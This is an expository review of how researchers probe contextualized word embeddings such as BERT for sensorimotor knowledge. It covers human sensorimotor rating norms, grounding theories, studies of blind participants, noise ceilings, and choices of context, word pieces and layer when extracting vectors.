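# Testing whether contextualized word embeddings encode sensorimotor knowledge

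## What the tests ask and why the answer is disputed

Sensorimotor knowledge is what people know about things from sensing them and acting on them. Much of what people know about a lemon is sensorimotor, such as its yellow color, its sour taste, the waxy, slightly pitted feel of its skin, and the fact that a hand can squeeze it. Language models such as BERT, which Google researchers released in 2018, learn from text alone and turn every word they process into a long list of numbers. Psychologists and computational linguists test whether those numbers encode sensorimotor knowledge, and they disagree about what a positive result would mean.

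The tests usually compare embeddings with norms, which are published tables of average human ratings for many words. Speed, Poort and colleagues (2025), in *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations*, took their words from Dutch norms that rate how strongly people experience a thing through each sense, on a scale from 0 to 5. Their twenty food words, such as "lemon", average 4.59 for taste, 3.94 for vision, 2.98 for smell, 2.75 for touch and 0.06 for hearing. A word's score for a sense is called its sensorimotor strength for that sense. Some norms also include scores for action with the hand, the mouth and other parts of the body.

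A model trained only on text could still pick up a good deal of sensorimotor knowledge. Recipes put "lemon" near "squeeze", "zest" and "sour", and the word appears in contexts similar to those of "lime" and "vinegar". Hardly anybody writes that lemons are silent, but text still provides evidence of it because "lemon" so rarely appears near "loud" or "hum".

### From a word to a vector, and from a vector to a rating

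An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector. *Decoding Word Embeddings with Brain-Based Semantic Features* (Chersoni, Santus and colleagues, 2021) describes embeddings as dense vectors that represent a word's meaning as a function of how the word is distributed in texts. Older methods such as Word2Vec and GloVe give each word a static embedding, a single vector that summarizes all its occurrences, so "lemon" has the same vector whether it means a fruit or a defective car.

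BERT computes a contextualized embedding, which is a new vector for each occurrence of a word. It splits the sentence into words and pieces of words, looks up a fixed starting vector for each piece and adds a signal for its position. The vectors then pass through a series of layers (twelve in the smaller of the two original versions, with 768 numbers to a vector). Each layer updates every vector with a weighted mix of the vectors in the sentence. After the last layer, the vector for "lemon" includes information from "squeezed" and "fish" in "She squeezed a lemon over the fish", and from "car" in "The car was a lemon". The weights come from training, where the main task is to predict words hidden from a passage and the weights are adjusted to improve the predictions. A second task is to tell whether one sentence followed another in the original text. Neither task involves ratings of taste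 or touch.

None of the 768 numbers in an embedding has a label, so researchers can't look up a word's sourness directly. Instead, they train a probe, a small second model that predicts human ratings of words from their embeddings, while the language model itself stays fixed. The simplest probe is a weighted sum, ŷ = w·x + b, where x is the embedding and ŷ is the predicted rating. Fitting it means choosing the weights w and the constant b that minimize the squared differences between the predicted and human ratings. The researchers then apply the formula to words not used in the fitting. If its taste scores for "lemon", "vinegar" and "carpet" follow the human ones, the embeddings contain information the formula could use. Chersoni and colleagues caution that this evidence is indirect, because a probe tests what can be extracted from an embedding rather than examining the embedding itself.

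### Three claims in the word "encode"

Papers in this field often conclude that an embedding "encodes" some property. This can mean that the property can be predicted from the embedding, that embeddings are arranged according to the property, or that the model uses information about the property. Evidence for one of these claims may not establish the others.

Prediction is the claim that a probe can recover the property from the vector. To support this claim, the probe must score well on unseen words. Researchers also need some assurance that the score doesn't come from the probe's own ability to learn the task, which they check using control tasks with arbitrary labels, or from a correlated property, such as being a food when the probe is meant to predict taste.

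Arrangement is the claim that the more similar two words' human ratings are, the closer their embeddings are. The usual evidence comes from representational similarity analysis (RSA). For n words, the researcher computes the distance between the words in each of the n(n−1)/2 pairs, once from the embeddings and once from the ratings, and correlates the two lists. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, explain why this adds to checking one sense at a time. "Pasta" and "roses" may both score high for smell, but people find pasta more similar to noodles because looks and taste also count.

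A model uses a property such as taste if it draws on that property when it processes language. Probe scores and correlations cannot establish this, so researchers have to intervene. They remove or alter the taste information in the vector, changing as little else as possible, and check whether the model's predictions change where taste matters (the missing word in "The lemon made him pull a ___ face") and stay the same elsewhere.

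A probe can recover a sensory property from word vectors even when the distances between the vectors don't match how people would arrange the words. In a made-up example, each vector has two numbers, one for taste strength and one for how common the word is. "Lemon" is (0.9, 10), "vinegar" is (0.9, 80) and "table" is (0.1, 12). A probe recovers taste perfectly by giving the second number a weight of zero, but "lemon" is 70 units from "vinegar" and only about 2 from "table". Both measurements would be the same whether the model's later computations depended heavily on the taste number or ignored it.

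### What the theories hold

Grounding links words to perception or action, rather than only to other words. Theories of grounded cognition hold that human concepts depend on such links. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou, a leading proponent, argues that concepts work by simulation, so that thinking of a lemon partly re-runs the states that go with seeing, tasting and squeezing one. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* recounts some of the supporting evidence from the brain, where action words activate the motor cortex and words for colour or movement activate the corresponding visual areas. The same paper reports the standing objection that much of this evidence is correlational. The motor cortex might become active as a by-product, after the reader has understood the word by other means.

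Stevan Harnad named the underlying difficulty the symbol grounding problem in 1990. Someone who speaks no Chinese cannot learn what Chinese words mean from a Chinese dictionary, because every definition leads only to more Chinese. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) extended this reasoning to language models. They call any observable realization of language "form". They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that people can use e to evoke. Intents concern things outside language. They argue that a model trained only on form receives expressions without the intents, so it lacks the signal it would need to learn the pairing, and more text does not supply that signal.

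Bender and Koller imagine an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two stranded English speakers and becomes very good at predicting one of them. It then cuts the cable and answers in that person's place. It handles small talk well. When the other castaway sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it can offer only a stock compliment, because it can't connect "coconut" and "rope" to anything it has seen, and when she asks how to fight off a bear, it has no useful answer. The example no longer predicts how models behave. GPT-2, a model from 2019, gave a useless reply when Bender and Koller tried the bear request on it. Today's models handle such requests competently, though many have also trained on images, so the argument doesn't apply to them. The point about reference is harder to refute. A learner with only text has no evident way to pick the coconut out of a row of objects.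 One could answer that if the arrangement of words matched the arrangement of things closely enough, a few known pairs of words and things might fix the rest, but those pairs would still have to come from somewhere other than text.

In a concession that matters for probing, Bender and Koller say that neural representations capture semantic similarity and that BERT has probably learned something about meaning. They call what it has learned a useful but incomplete reflection of meaning.

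Max Louwerse also starts from the dependence of words on other words, but draws a more hopeful conclusion. According to his symbol interdependency theory, which Louwerse and Connell (2011) summarize, linguistic statistics and sensorimotor simulation interact in comprehension. Speakers talk about the world they perceive, so their language comes to reflect regularities in their perception. People respond faster to "attic" and "basement" when "attic" appears above "basement" on the screen, and psychologists took this as a sign that readers picture a house. Louwerse's rival explanation is that people also tend to mention attics before basements, so familiarity with the word order could produce the effect. In *Symbol interdependency in symbolic and embodied cognition* (2011), he argued more broadly that distributional information can explain findings that others had attributed to perceptual simulation.

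In *Implicit Communication of Word Meaning Through Co-occurrence*, van Paridon and Lupyan give good evidence of how perception gets into word statistics. They trained static embeddings on American fiction and located nine colour words on scales such as cold–hot. To place "blue" on that scale, they subtracted the vector for "cold" from the vector for "hot" and took the cosine between the result and the vector for "blue". These values predicted how people rate the same associations, with a standardized effect of 0.40 for sighted raters and 0.33 for raters blind from birth. They then deleted parts of the training text and retrained the embeddings. Removing every sentence in which a colour word and a scale word occur together made no meaningful difference. Removing sentences with words that volunteers had named as links between the two, such as "ice" for blue and cold, weakened the effect considerably.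 That second deletion removed 31 percent of the corpus, so some weakening was likely anyway, but another deletion that removed 80 percent weakened the effect less. Most of the signal seems to come from indirect links, such as "blue" occurring near "ice" and "ice" near "cold".

Hybrid accounts hold that people build meanings from both language and perception. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* (Trott and Bergen, 2026) cites Andrews, Vigliocco and Vinson, who treat the two as separate bodies of data that a learner combines. Louwerse differs mainly in emphasis. He stresses how much perceptual information language already records, while hybrid theorists expect each source to hold something the other lacks. One of Trott and Bergen's results supports the hybrid view. When they predicted how closely related people judge two uses of an ambiguous word, sensorimotor ratings improved the prediction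 beyond what a measure from word statistics achieved. A better measure from word statistics might close that gap.

### What people born blind know

Studies of people blind from birth can test how far language can stand in for a sense. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) had 20 adults blind from birth and a sighted comparison group sort the names of 30 animals by shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups' sortings correlated at 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for colour. If blind people learned appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, the groups should have agreed most on colour, because sighted participants found it the easiest property to put into words. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people infer appearance from what kind of animal something is and where it lives. Such inference works for feathers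 and wings but not for the greyness of elephants. It also misses finer groupings, as only the sighted participants put hippo, rhino, elephant and pig together by skin texture.

Blind and sighted people agree more about colour when it follows from an object's purpose. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 congenitally blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours various artefacts are likely to have. Blind participants' answers correlated with those of a sighted reference group at 0.59 on average, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. Both groups said a fairy tale book would have more colours than an instruction manual, and blind participants explained such answers by what the makers wanted, for instance to hold a child's attention.

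In the same study, GPT-4 answered the questions too, and its answers correlated at 0.5 with those of each group. Within matched pairs such as the two books, the differences between GPT-4's answers correlated with the differences between blind people's answers (0.60), but not reliably with those between sighted people's answers (0.23). Hauptman and colleagues describe their version of GPT-4 as trained exclusively on text, but Xu and colleagues class GPT-4 as a model with visual training, so these results are weak evidence about the effects of text alone.

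Blind people's success is weaker evidence than often claimed that a text-only model could do the same, because blind people learn from more than text. A blind person has held, smelled and tasted lemons and lacks only the sight of them, while the model has no sensory experience of them at all. She also learned her language among people, with the objects they were talking about at hand, and she can work out how things look from what they are for. Whether language models do anything comparable is an open question. Models do have the advantage of far more text. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3's training text amounts to 20,000 years of human reading. The two cases are most alike for colour, which can't be felt or heard, so a blind person must learn about it largely through language.

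### What each position expects of a probe

Symbol interdependency predicts that probes will do well on text-only models, even those with static embeddings, and best on whatever speakers talk about most. Grounded cognition, as a theory of human minds, allows for language to carry traces of perception. Its adherents would still expect lower scores for touch, smell and bodily action than for properties less tied to the body, and higher scores from multimodal models, which also receive images or sound. A hybrid theorist expects decent scores, with a shortfall that more text does not remove. Bender and Koller's argument is compatible with any score, because a vector can reflect the ratings even if the model has no link between words and the things they refer to.

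None of these positions predicts a specific correlation, so a moderate one is compatible with nearly all of them. Researchers can learn more from which senses a probe recovers, whether it recovers actions less well, and what changes when a model receives images. Failures also need careful interpretation, because a probe that computes a weighted sum of a vector's values can miss information the vector encodes nonlinearly.

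Even a perfect score would not show that a model has experience of anything. A probe learns to predict questionnaire ratings, and one can arrive at those ratings without the experience they describe. Speed and colleagues had 17 early-blind and 17 sighted Dutch speakers rate 100 nouns, asking how "people", rather than "you", experience each thing. The average rating for vision was 4.09 in the blind group and 4.36 in the sighted group. This difference was not statistically significant, though a modest real difference could go undetected in groups this small. The groups did differ on touch, which the blind group rated higher, at 3.35 against 2.74. The blind participants' ratings therefore reflected how they themselves know objects, but their ratings for vision were still close to those of sighted participants.

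## Choosing the human ratings to test against

A probe learns to predict whatever its ratings measure, so the choice of ratings determines what a good score can mean. Some datasets record how strongly people experience a thing through each sense. Others record finer qualities such as speed or brightness, or the properties people write down when describing a thing. The datasets range from about 500 words to about 40,000.

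### How the Lancaster norms measure strength

*The Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms* (Lynott, Connell and colleagues, 2019) is the largest English set, with ratings for 39,707 concepts, most of them single words and the rest two-word phrases such as "bus stop". The researchers recruited 3,500 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. In the perception survey, raters read "To what extent do you experience WORD", with the word filled in, above six scales for seeing, hearing, touching, smelling, tasting and sensations inside the body (interoception), which include hunger, nausea and the bodily side of fear. In the action survey, the question continued "by performing an action with the", and the five scales were for the foot or leg, the hand or arm, the head excluding the mouth, the mouth or throat, and the torso. All scales ran from 0 (not at all) to 5 (greatly).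 A word's strength on a dimension is its average rating, from about 18 raters for perception and 19 for action.

Lynott and colleagues opened each list with five words to show raters the range of the scales. They mixed five control words in with the rest and threw out any set of answers that barely matched earlier ratings of those five. Raters could tick a box for words they didn't know. Each word on the list was one that at least 85 percent of an earlier sample had said they knew, but only 16 of 35 people felt able to rate "languidly" on the six senses. The norms include the proportion of raters who knew each word, so researchers can drop the obscure ones. Lancaster University hosts a page for looking words up.

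Some profiles are very simple. "Rainbow" scores 4.68 for vision and zero for the other five senses, and "blink" scores 4.75 for the head and zero for every other body part. Most words are more mixed. Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, used the same eleven dimensions and the same 0–5 scale for Mandarin, and they give two complete profiles:

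| Dimension | "breakfast" | "longing" |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | 3.60 | 1.45 |
| Hearing | 1.50 | 1.15 |
| Taste | 4.50 | 0.55 |
| Smell | 3.90 | 0.50 |
| Touch | 2.70 | 1.05 |
| Interoception | 2.95 | 4.15 |
| Foot/leg | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Hand/arm | 2.65 | 0.85 |
| Mouth/throat | 3.80 | 1.05 |
| Head | 2.15 | 0.65 |
| Torso | 1.45 | 0.65 |

Several other languages have comparable norms. *The Italian Sensorimotor Norms* (Repetto, Rodella and colleagues, 2022) covers 959 nouns and verbs on all eleven dimensions, and NoRaRe, an online catalogue of word ratings, includes Dutch ratings of 24,000 words on the six senses. Ratings are not interchangeable across languages. Interoception averages 1.03 in the English norms, 2.08 in the Italian and 2.56 in the Mandarin, while head action averages 2.28, 2.31 and 1.10 respectively. The choice of words explains part of the difference, since Repetto and colleagues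 took most of theirs from a set of emotion norms. Raters may also understand the labels differently. English speakers apparently count thinking as a head action, since "daydream" is among the words whose dominant body part is the head.

### Strength and value

A strength rating doesn't show which quality people experience through a sense. That quality, such as sour, grey or rough, is called the value. "Lemon" and "honey" could have the same high taste rating, even though lemons are sour and honey is sweet. Similarly, "push" and "pull" can both score high for the hand and arm, even though the movements differ.

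Wingfield and Connell (2022), in *Sensorimotor distance*, show how much the strength profiles leave out. They treated each Lancaster profile as a vector of eleven numbers and computed the cosine distance between every pair of concepts, nearly 800 million pairs in total. The closest pair was "cyan" and "pixilation", at 0.0002 on a scale from 0 to 1. One is a colour and the other a flaw in a digital image, but people experience both almost entirely by sight. "Alligator" and "monster" are also close. Wingfield and Connell consider this an advantage of their measure, because it finds resemblances that a taxonomy misses. It is also a reason for caution in a probing study, because a probe could reproduce all eleven ratings perfectly without any information about which colour cyan is.

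The same distinction explains how Speed and colleagues' blind participants could give vision ratings close to those of sighted people, even though the blind participants in Kim and colleagues' study had trouble with the colours of animals. A person can know that people see elephants without knowing that elephants are grey.

Strength ratings also don't show how the raters learned what they know. Few people have touched an alligator, yet raters gave it a score for touch. Wingfield and Connell accept that a word can be grounded indirectly, through other people's experience or through inference from language. When a probe recovers such a rating from a text-only model, the model and the raters may have drawn on much the same descriptions.

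### Data that record values

In 2016 the neurologist Jeffrey Binder and colleagues published ratings of 535 English words on 65 features, using a scale from 0 to 6. They chose features that correspond to kinds of information the brain processes, including emotion and time as well as the senses. Within a sense, the questions are more specific than Lancaster's. Trott and Bergen cite the questions of whether a thing is fast or slow and whether it is hot or cold. A researcher has to check the wording of each question, because soup and ice would both score high on an item that asks how far something is "hot or cold to the touch". Taste has only one feature, so the Binder ratings can't separate sour from sweet.

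Property lists come closer to recording values, since they can say in the raters' own words that a lemon is sour. Ken McRae and colleagues (2005) asked people to write down the properties of the things named by 541 nouns, and counted how many people gave each property. In the extract that Chersoni and colleagues print, 18 people wrote that a car has four wheels, 11 that it is expensive, 9 that it is fast and 9 that it is a vehicle.

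The weakness of property lists is that people leave properties out. Most properties have a count of zero for most words, and a zero can mean either that the property is false or that nobody mentioned it. Wingfield and Connell point out that "toy" has no perceptual or action properties in McRae's norms, though children see and handle toys. A probe that correctly predicted "has a colour" for "toy" would therefore be scored as wrong. The lists also lean heavily towards concrete nouns. A later collection by Buchanan and colleagues covers almost 4,500 concepts but still has no action properties for "music".

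Some rating studies fall between these designs. In *Perceptual and motor attribute ratings for 559 object concepts* (Amsel, Urbach and Kutas, 2012), about 23 people rated each noun on colour, motion, sound, smell, taste, graspability and pain. Graspability is more specific than Lancaster's hand and arm dimension, which doesn't separate grasping a thing from pointing at it or pushing it.

The finer datasets are all small. A BERT vector has 768 numbers, which is more than the number of words in the Binder, McRae or Amsel sets, and this makes it harder to fit a probe accurately. Researchers who want values for many words may have to collect their own ratings on a scale such as sweet–sour, much as van Paridon and Lupyan collected ratings of colours on a cold–hot scale.

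### Rater disagreement and the noise ceiling

Raters disagree, so part of every average is noise that no model could predict. The usual measure of reliability is Cronbach's alpha, which estimates how well the averages would correlate with those from another group of raters of the same size. For the senses in the Lancaster norms, alpha ranges from 0.90 for vision to 0.96 for taste. For the body parts, it ranges from 0.85 for the head to 0.93 for the foot and leg.

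These figures describe averages, and individuals agree much less. If k raters correlate with one another at r̄ on average, alpha is roughly

α = k·r̄ / (1 + (k − 1)·r̄)

so 18 raters who correlate at only 0.33 still give an alpha of 0.90. Trott and Bergen, whose raters judged words in sentences, measured individual agreement directly. One person's ratings correlated with the average of everybody else's at 0.64 for perception and 0.47 for action. A model that reaches 0.70 against average ratings may therefore have beaten a typical individual, but that doesn't put it above the level of human knowledge.

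The effect of noise on a correlation follows from the attenuation formula,

r_observed = r_true × √(R_model × R_ratings)

where each R is a reliability between 0 and 1, and r_true is the correlation one would find with noiseless measurements. A fitted probe gives the same prediction every time it receives the same vector, so R_model is 1. Even a perfect model of the raters' shared opinion could then be expected to reach only √R_ratings, the noise ceiling. With alpha as the reliability, the ceiling is √0.90 = 0.95 for vision in the Lancaster norms and √0.85 = 0.92 for the head. Noise among raters is thus a poor excuse for a correlation of 0.5 on this dataset.

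Correcting for reliability matters more when reliability varies between dimensions. In Chen and colleagues' norms, alpha is 0.949 for taste and 0.698 for head action, which gives ceilings of 0.97 and 0.84. If a probe scores 0.60 on both, dividing by the ceilings gives 0.62 for taste and 0.72 for head action, so the probe has recovered head action better than taste.

The alpha used in such corrections depends on the mix of words, and the Lancaster lists deliberately mixed concrete words with abstract ones. Taste ratings vary less among foods alone, so the same disagreement between raters lowers reliability more, and a study restricted to foods needs its own reliability estimate. Alpha also measures only disagreement within one survey. When Chen and colleagues compared their ratings with an earlier Mandarin set on the same eleven dimensions, the rank correlation for shared words averaged 0.62,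 well below what their alphas (0.86 on average) would suggest if the earlier set was about as reliable. This shortfall presumably comes from differences in the raters, the instructions and the surrounding words. A probe trained and tested on a single survey can learn that survey's quirks, and its score will then overstate how well it would do on another. It is safest to test the probe on a second set of norms as well.

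### Crowded, correlated and ambiguous ratings

Most words have little to do with taste or smell. The Lancaster averages are 0.32 for taste and 0.39 for smell, against 2.90 for vision, and in the Mandarin norms over 80 percent of words fall below 1.0 on both. Small differences between such low ratings mean little, because with 18 raters, one person who answers 4 when everyone else answers 0 raises the average by 0.22. A rank correlation still gives weight to the order of all these near-zero words, so it may be low even if the probe separates foods from everything else.

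Squared error has the opposite problem. If a model guesses the average rating for every word, its mean squared error equals the variance of the ratings, which in the Lancaster norms is about 0.49 for taste and 0.98 for hearing. Taste therefore looks twice as easy to predict as hearing, even when the model has learned nothing. Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026), in *Words that make SENSE*, found their lowest errors on taste and smell and concluded that word statistics capture these senses well, whereas taste had the lowest rank correlation in Chen and colleagues' study. The two studies also used different languages and embeddings, but the choice of measure alone could produce much of this contradiction. Reporting each dimension's error relative to the error from guessing the average corrects for the difference in variance.

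The eleven dimensions also overlap too much to count as eleven independent tests. In the Mandarin norms, taste correlates with smell at 0.81 and leg action with torso action at 0.87. Lynott and colleagues found that four underlying components accounted for much of the variation in the English ratings, leaving only 12 percent of the variance in taste unexplained, compared with 43 percent for the head. A probe that had learned only whether a word names a food would do fairly well on taste, smell and mouth action. Words that involve one dimension without another that usually accompanies it give a stricter test. Examples are "perfume" (smell without taste), "salty" (taste without smell), "heat" (touch without sight) and "cloud" (sight without touch).

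Finally, nearly all of these raters saw words without a sentence. Trott and Bergen cite estimates that 7 to 15 percent of English words have unrelated meanings and that as many as 84 percent have several related ones. Repetto and colleagues gave their raters no instructions about ambiguous words, so each person presumably rated whichever meaning came to mind. If half the raters of "bat" think of the animal and answer 0 for hand action, and half think of the baseball bat and answer 5, the average of 2.5 describes neither. Usually one meaning dominates, and Trott and Bergen found that Lancaster profiles are closer to a word's more dominant meaning. For "market", the English ratings fit a fish market or a flea market better than the stock market. An embedding averaged over newspaper text might reflect the stock market more, and the probe would then score badly on "market" because the vector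 and the rating concern different meanings. Ratings of words in sentences avoid this mismatch, but so far they cover few words.

### Reducing a profile to one number

Some studies need only a single figure for how sensorimotor a word is overall. The simplest is maximum strength, the highest of the eleven ratings. Minkowski-3 strength also takes the other dimensions into account, but gives the strong ones more weight:

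M₃ = (r₁³ + r₂³ + … + r₁₁³)^(1/3)

For the two Mandarin words in the table, maximum strength is nearly equal, at 4.50 for "breakfast" and 4.15 for "longing". Minkowski-3 gives 6.93 and 4.31, because breakfast strongly involves several senses and the mouth, while longing involves little besides interoception. Of the six candidates Lynott and colleagues compared, Minkowski-3 best predicted how quickly and accurately people tell real words from made-up ones, though it explained only 0.7 to 2.0 percent of the variance beyond word length, frequency and similar properties. In Chen and colleagues' replication, it ranked first for predicting errors and second for speed.

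A composite rating is useful for selecting words or matching two groups of them, but it is a poor target for a probe. A probe that predicted it well would not show which sense or body part the embedding has information about, and might only be separating concrete words from abstract ones.

### Matching the question to the ratings

| Question about the embedding | Suitable ratings | Main limitation |
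|---|---|---|
| Does it record which senses and body parts a concept involves? | Lancaster norms, or their counterparts in other languages | Strength only, so no evidence about sour, grey or rough |
| Does it record qualities such as speed or brightness? | Binder features | 535 words, and some qualities have no feature of their own |
| Does it record specific facts, such as having four wheels? | McRae's and similar property lists | A missing property may still be true |
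| Does it record whether people can grasp an object? | Amsel and colleagues' ratings | 559 nouns, all for concrete objects |
| Does it place concepts with similar sensorimotor profiles close together? | Distances between full Lancaster profiles | "Cyan" and "pixilation" count as nearly identical |
| Does it record a quality that no published norms cover, such as sourness? | New ratings on a scale made for the purpose | Cost, and usually few words |

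## Extracting a vector for a word from a contextual model

The norms give a word one rating per dimension, but a contextual model produces many vectors for it. The smaller BERT has an input layer and twelve more layers, so a word that occurs in 50 sentences has 650 vectors, and more if the model splits the word into pieces. Before fitting a probe, researchers have to reduce these to a type vector, a single vector that represents the word in general. To do this, they choose which input, positions and layers to use, and a bad choice can lower the score as much as using a weaker model.

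### The word alone or in sentences

Giving the model the word by itself takes the least work. But language models learn from running text, so a bare word is unusual input, and it doesn't show which meaning applies. Vulić, Ponti and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics*, compared vectors for isolated words with vectors averaged over sentences containing the word. They tested BERT models for six languages on tasks such as judging how similar two words are and finding a word's translation. The averaged vectors generally did better, but by varying amounts. With ten sentences per word, the English–German translation score rose from 0.47 to 0.53 (1 would mean that the right translation always came first), while the English–Russian score fell from 0.49 to 0.46.

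The gain from context is more consistent for human ratings. In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) fitted linear probes on ten models for 58 word properties, including all eleven Lancaster dimensions. They entered each word alone, in the question "What is the meaning of the word lemon?", and in 50 sentences from the web, averaging the vectors from those sentences. Context improved the results for every property and raised the median R², the share of the variance in the ratings that a probe explains, by 0.106. The 50-sentence average did slightly better than the question, but using it for the whole Lancaster list means processing about two million sentences instead of 40,000 questions.

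The question can work better than averaging when researchers compare distances between vectors instead of fitting a probe. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) had eight language models repeatedly pick the two words most related to a cue from a list of sixteen. They then correlated the similarities implied by these choices with the similarities between the models' own vectors for 5,000 nouns. The mean correlation was 0.35 for vectors averaged over 50 sentences, 0.43 for the question and 0.46 for vectors taken from the task's own prompt. A prompt that resembles the task has an advantage in this comparison, but the question vectors also matched similarities from fastText, a static embedding, better than the averaged vectors did (0.21 against 0.15). Schiekiera and colleagues suggest that averaging mixes a word's senses and topics. This mixing affects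 a plain distance, but a fitted probe can discount it, which may be why the two studies disagree.

### How many sentences, and which ones

If a word's vector varies from sentence to sentence with variance σ², its average over n independent sentences has variance σ²/n. Averaging over ten sentences removes 90 percent of the variance and averaging over a hundred removes 99 percent, so the gains soon become small. Vulić and colleagues found only marginal improvements from ten sentences to a hundred, and Tikhomirova and Wulff settled on 50 after pilot tests. Chersoni and colleagues averaged over 1,000, which does no harm but probably adds little.

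A larger sample doesn't help if the sentences use the word in a different sense from the one the raters had in mind. Turton, Vinson and Smith (2020), in *Deriving Contextualised Semantic Features from BERT (and Other Transformer Model) Embeddings*, predicted the 65 Binder features from type vectors, using a small neural network as the probe. They first averaged over 250 random sentences per word, then over ten sentences hand-picked to fit the meaning suggested by the ratings, such as the limb rather than the weapon for "arm". The mean R² rose from 0.679 to 0.729 for the larger BERT, and from 0.674 to 0.741 for the larger version of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with more training data. Some of this gain may be artificial, because they chose the sentences using the ratings the probe had to predict. It is safer for someone who hasn't seen the ratings to choose the sentences.

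There is less evidence on the choice of corpus. Vulić and colleagues took their English sentences from European Parliament debates, where "lemon" presumably comes up more often in discussions of trade than of taste, and left the effect of the corpus to later work. *Improving Interpretability of Lexical Semantic Change with Neurobiological Features* (Oda, Takamura and colleagues, 2026) compared two periods of American English. A linear probe for the Binder features had almost the same mean squared error with sentences from 1910–2010 (0.571) as with those from 1960–2010 (0.569). Genre could matter more than period. General web text is a sensible default because it includes recipes and product reviews as well as news.

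### Word pieces and special tokens

An uncommon word such as "languidly" may reach the model as two or three pieces, each with its own vector. Researchers usually take the first piece, the last piece or the mean of all pieces. Turton and colleagues compared these on the smaller versions of four models, and their mean R² across the Binder features, at each model's best layer, was as follows:

| Model | First piece | Last piece | Mean of pieces |
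|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.657 | 0.671 | 0.667 |
| RoBERTa | 0.647 | 0.652 | 0.658 |
| XLNet | 0.645 | 0.652 | 0.657 |
| GPT-2 | 0.520 | 0.615 | 0.591 |

The first piece was the worst choice for every model, and by a wide margin for GPT-2, which computes the first piece's vector before it processes the rest of the word. The last piece and the mean differed little in the other three models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) uses the last piece, citing earlier evidence that word-level meaning is found there, but the mean is more common in recent work on human ratings. For a left-to-right model such as GPT-2, the last piece looks safer.

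Some researchers avoid the problem by leaving out words that the tokenizer splits. Oda and colleagues, for example, analyze only words in BERT's vocabulary. Doing the same with the Lancaster norms would remove many rarer words, so the results would apply mainly to common ones.

BERT also places a marker called the CLS token at the start of every input, and researchers often use its vector to summarize the whole input. This vector is a poor substitute for the word's own vector. When Vulić and colleagues included it in the average over a word's pieces, their English–German score fell from 0.446 to 0.331. Henlein and Mehler (2022), in *What do Toothbrushes do in the Kitchen?*, also got better results from the word's pieces than from CLS. GPT models have no CLS token, so using it would prevent a like-for-like comparison with them.

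### Which layer

Many studies use the last layer by default. In 2020 the evidence on whether higher or lower layers work better was contradictory. Turton and colleagues found that R² for the Binder features generally rose through BERT's layers and fell near the end. Vulić and colleagues got their best single-layer results from layers 1 to 5. In English, the correlation with human judgements of word similarity was 0.513 at layer 1 and 0.390 at layer 12. Averages over several lower layers did better than any single layer.

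Much of the contradiction probably comes from how the two groups used the vectors. Vulić and colleagues mostly measured how close vectors were to one another, while Turton and colleagues trained a probe. One of Vulić's tasks did involve training, with a network that learned to classify the relation between two words, such as synonym or opposite. Its scores hardly depended on the layer:

| Layers used (isolated words) | English–German translation, by closeness | English word relations, by trained network |
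|---|---|---|
| Input layer to layer 2 | 0.390 | 0.688 |
| Input layer to layer 12 | 0.446 | 0.714 |
| Layer 12 only | 0.104 | 0.683 |

Random vectors scored 0.473 on the relations task, so layer 12 still held much of the information that the translation test failed to find.

Tikhomirova and Wulff also found evidence against using the last layer. In the ten models they tested, which include newer ones such as Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B, it was never the best for any property. They scored layers by selectivity, a probe's R² minus its R² on shuffled ratings. In the left-to-right models, fewer than 1 percent of the best layers were in the last fifth of the network. The exact layer matters less than this might suggest, because with words in context much of the network stayed within 80 to 90 percent of the peak.

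The best layer also depends on the input. In Schiekiera and colleagues' experiment, the match with the models' choices peaked about 30 percent of the way through the network for vectors from prompts, but at 72 percent for vectors averaged over 50 sentences. Similarly, *Modelling General Properties of Nouns by Selectively Averaging Contextualised Embeddings* (2020) reports that Bommasani and colleagues found later layers do better when the average covers many occurrences. Readers therefore need to know the extraction method to interpret a claim that taste "is in layer 20".

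Sensory and abstract features don't separate neatly by layer. Turton and colleagues grouped the Binder features by their layer profiles, and the groups matched Binder's own categories about as well as random groups would. Sensory features also weren't harder to predict overall. With the hand-picked sentences, the larger BERT reached an R² of 0.93 for taste and 0.86 for shape, compared with 0.83 for cognition and 0.68 for "happy". It did worse on particular qualities, including darkness (0.39) and slowness (0.47). Tikhomirova and Wulff did find a consistent order across models, but it runs from word frequency in earlier layers to experience and emotion in later ones.

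### Left-to-right models

Models such as GPT-2 and Meta's Llama compute the vector at each position from that position and the ones before it. The vector for "lemon" is therefore identical at every layer in "The lemon was sour" and "The lemon needed a new gearbox", because the same word precedes it in both. BERT's vectors for "lemon" would differ, because BERT also uses the words that follow. In models like GPT-2, the last layer is used to predict the next word, so its vector at "lemon" may carry more information about likely next words, such as "juice", than about lemons.

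Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, demonstrated the limitation with five-word sentences. They tried to predict a property of one word, such as whether the subject is animate, from the vectors of the other words. Predictions from Llama's vectors were poor at positions before that word, while predictions from BERT's were good at every position.

This handicap doesn't necessarily carry over to sensorimotor ratings. Feng and colleagues used only the last layer, yet found that Llama models with 1.3 and 7 billion parameters did about as well as BERT on Trott and Bergen's ratings of words in sentences. GPT-2 was the weakest model in Turton and colleagues' comparison five years earlier, but that result doesn't generalize to all left-to-right models.

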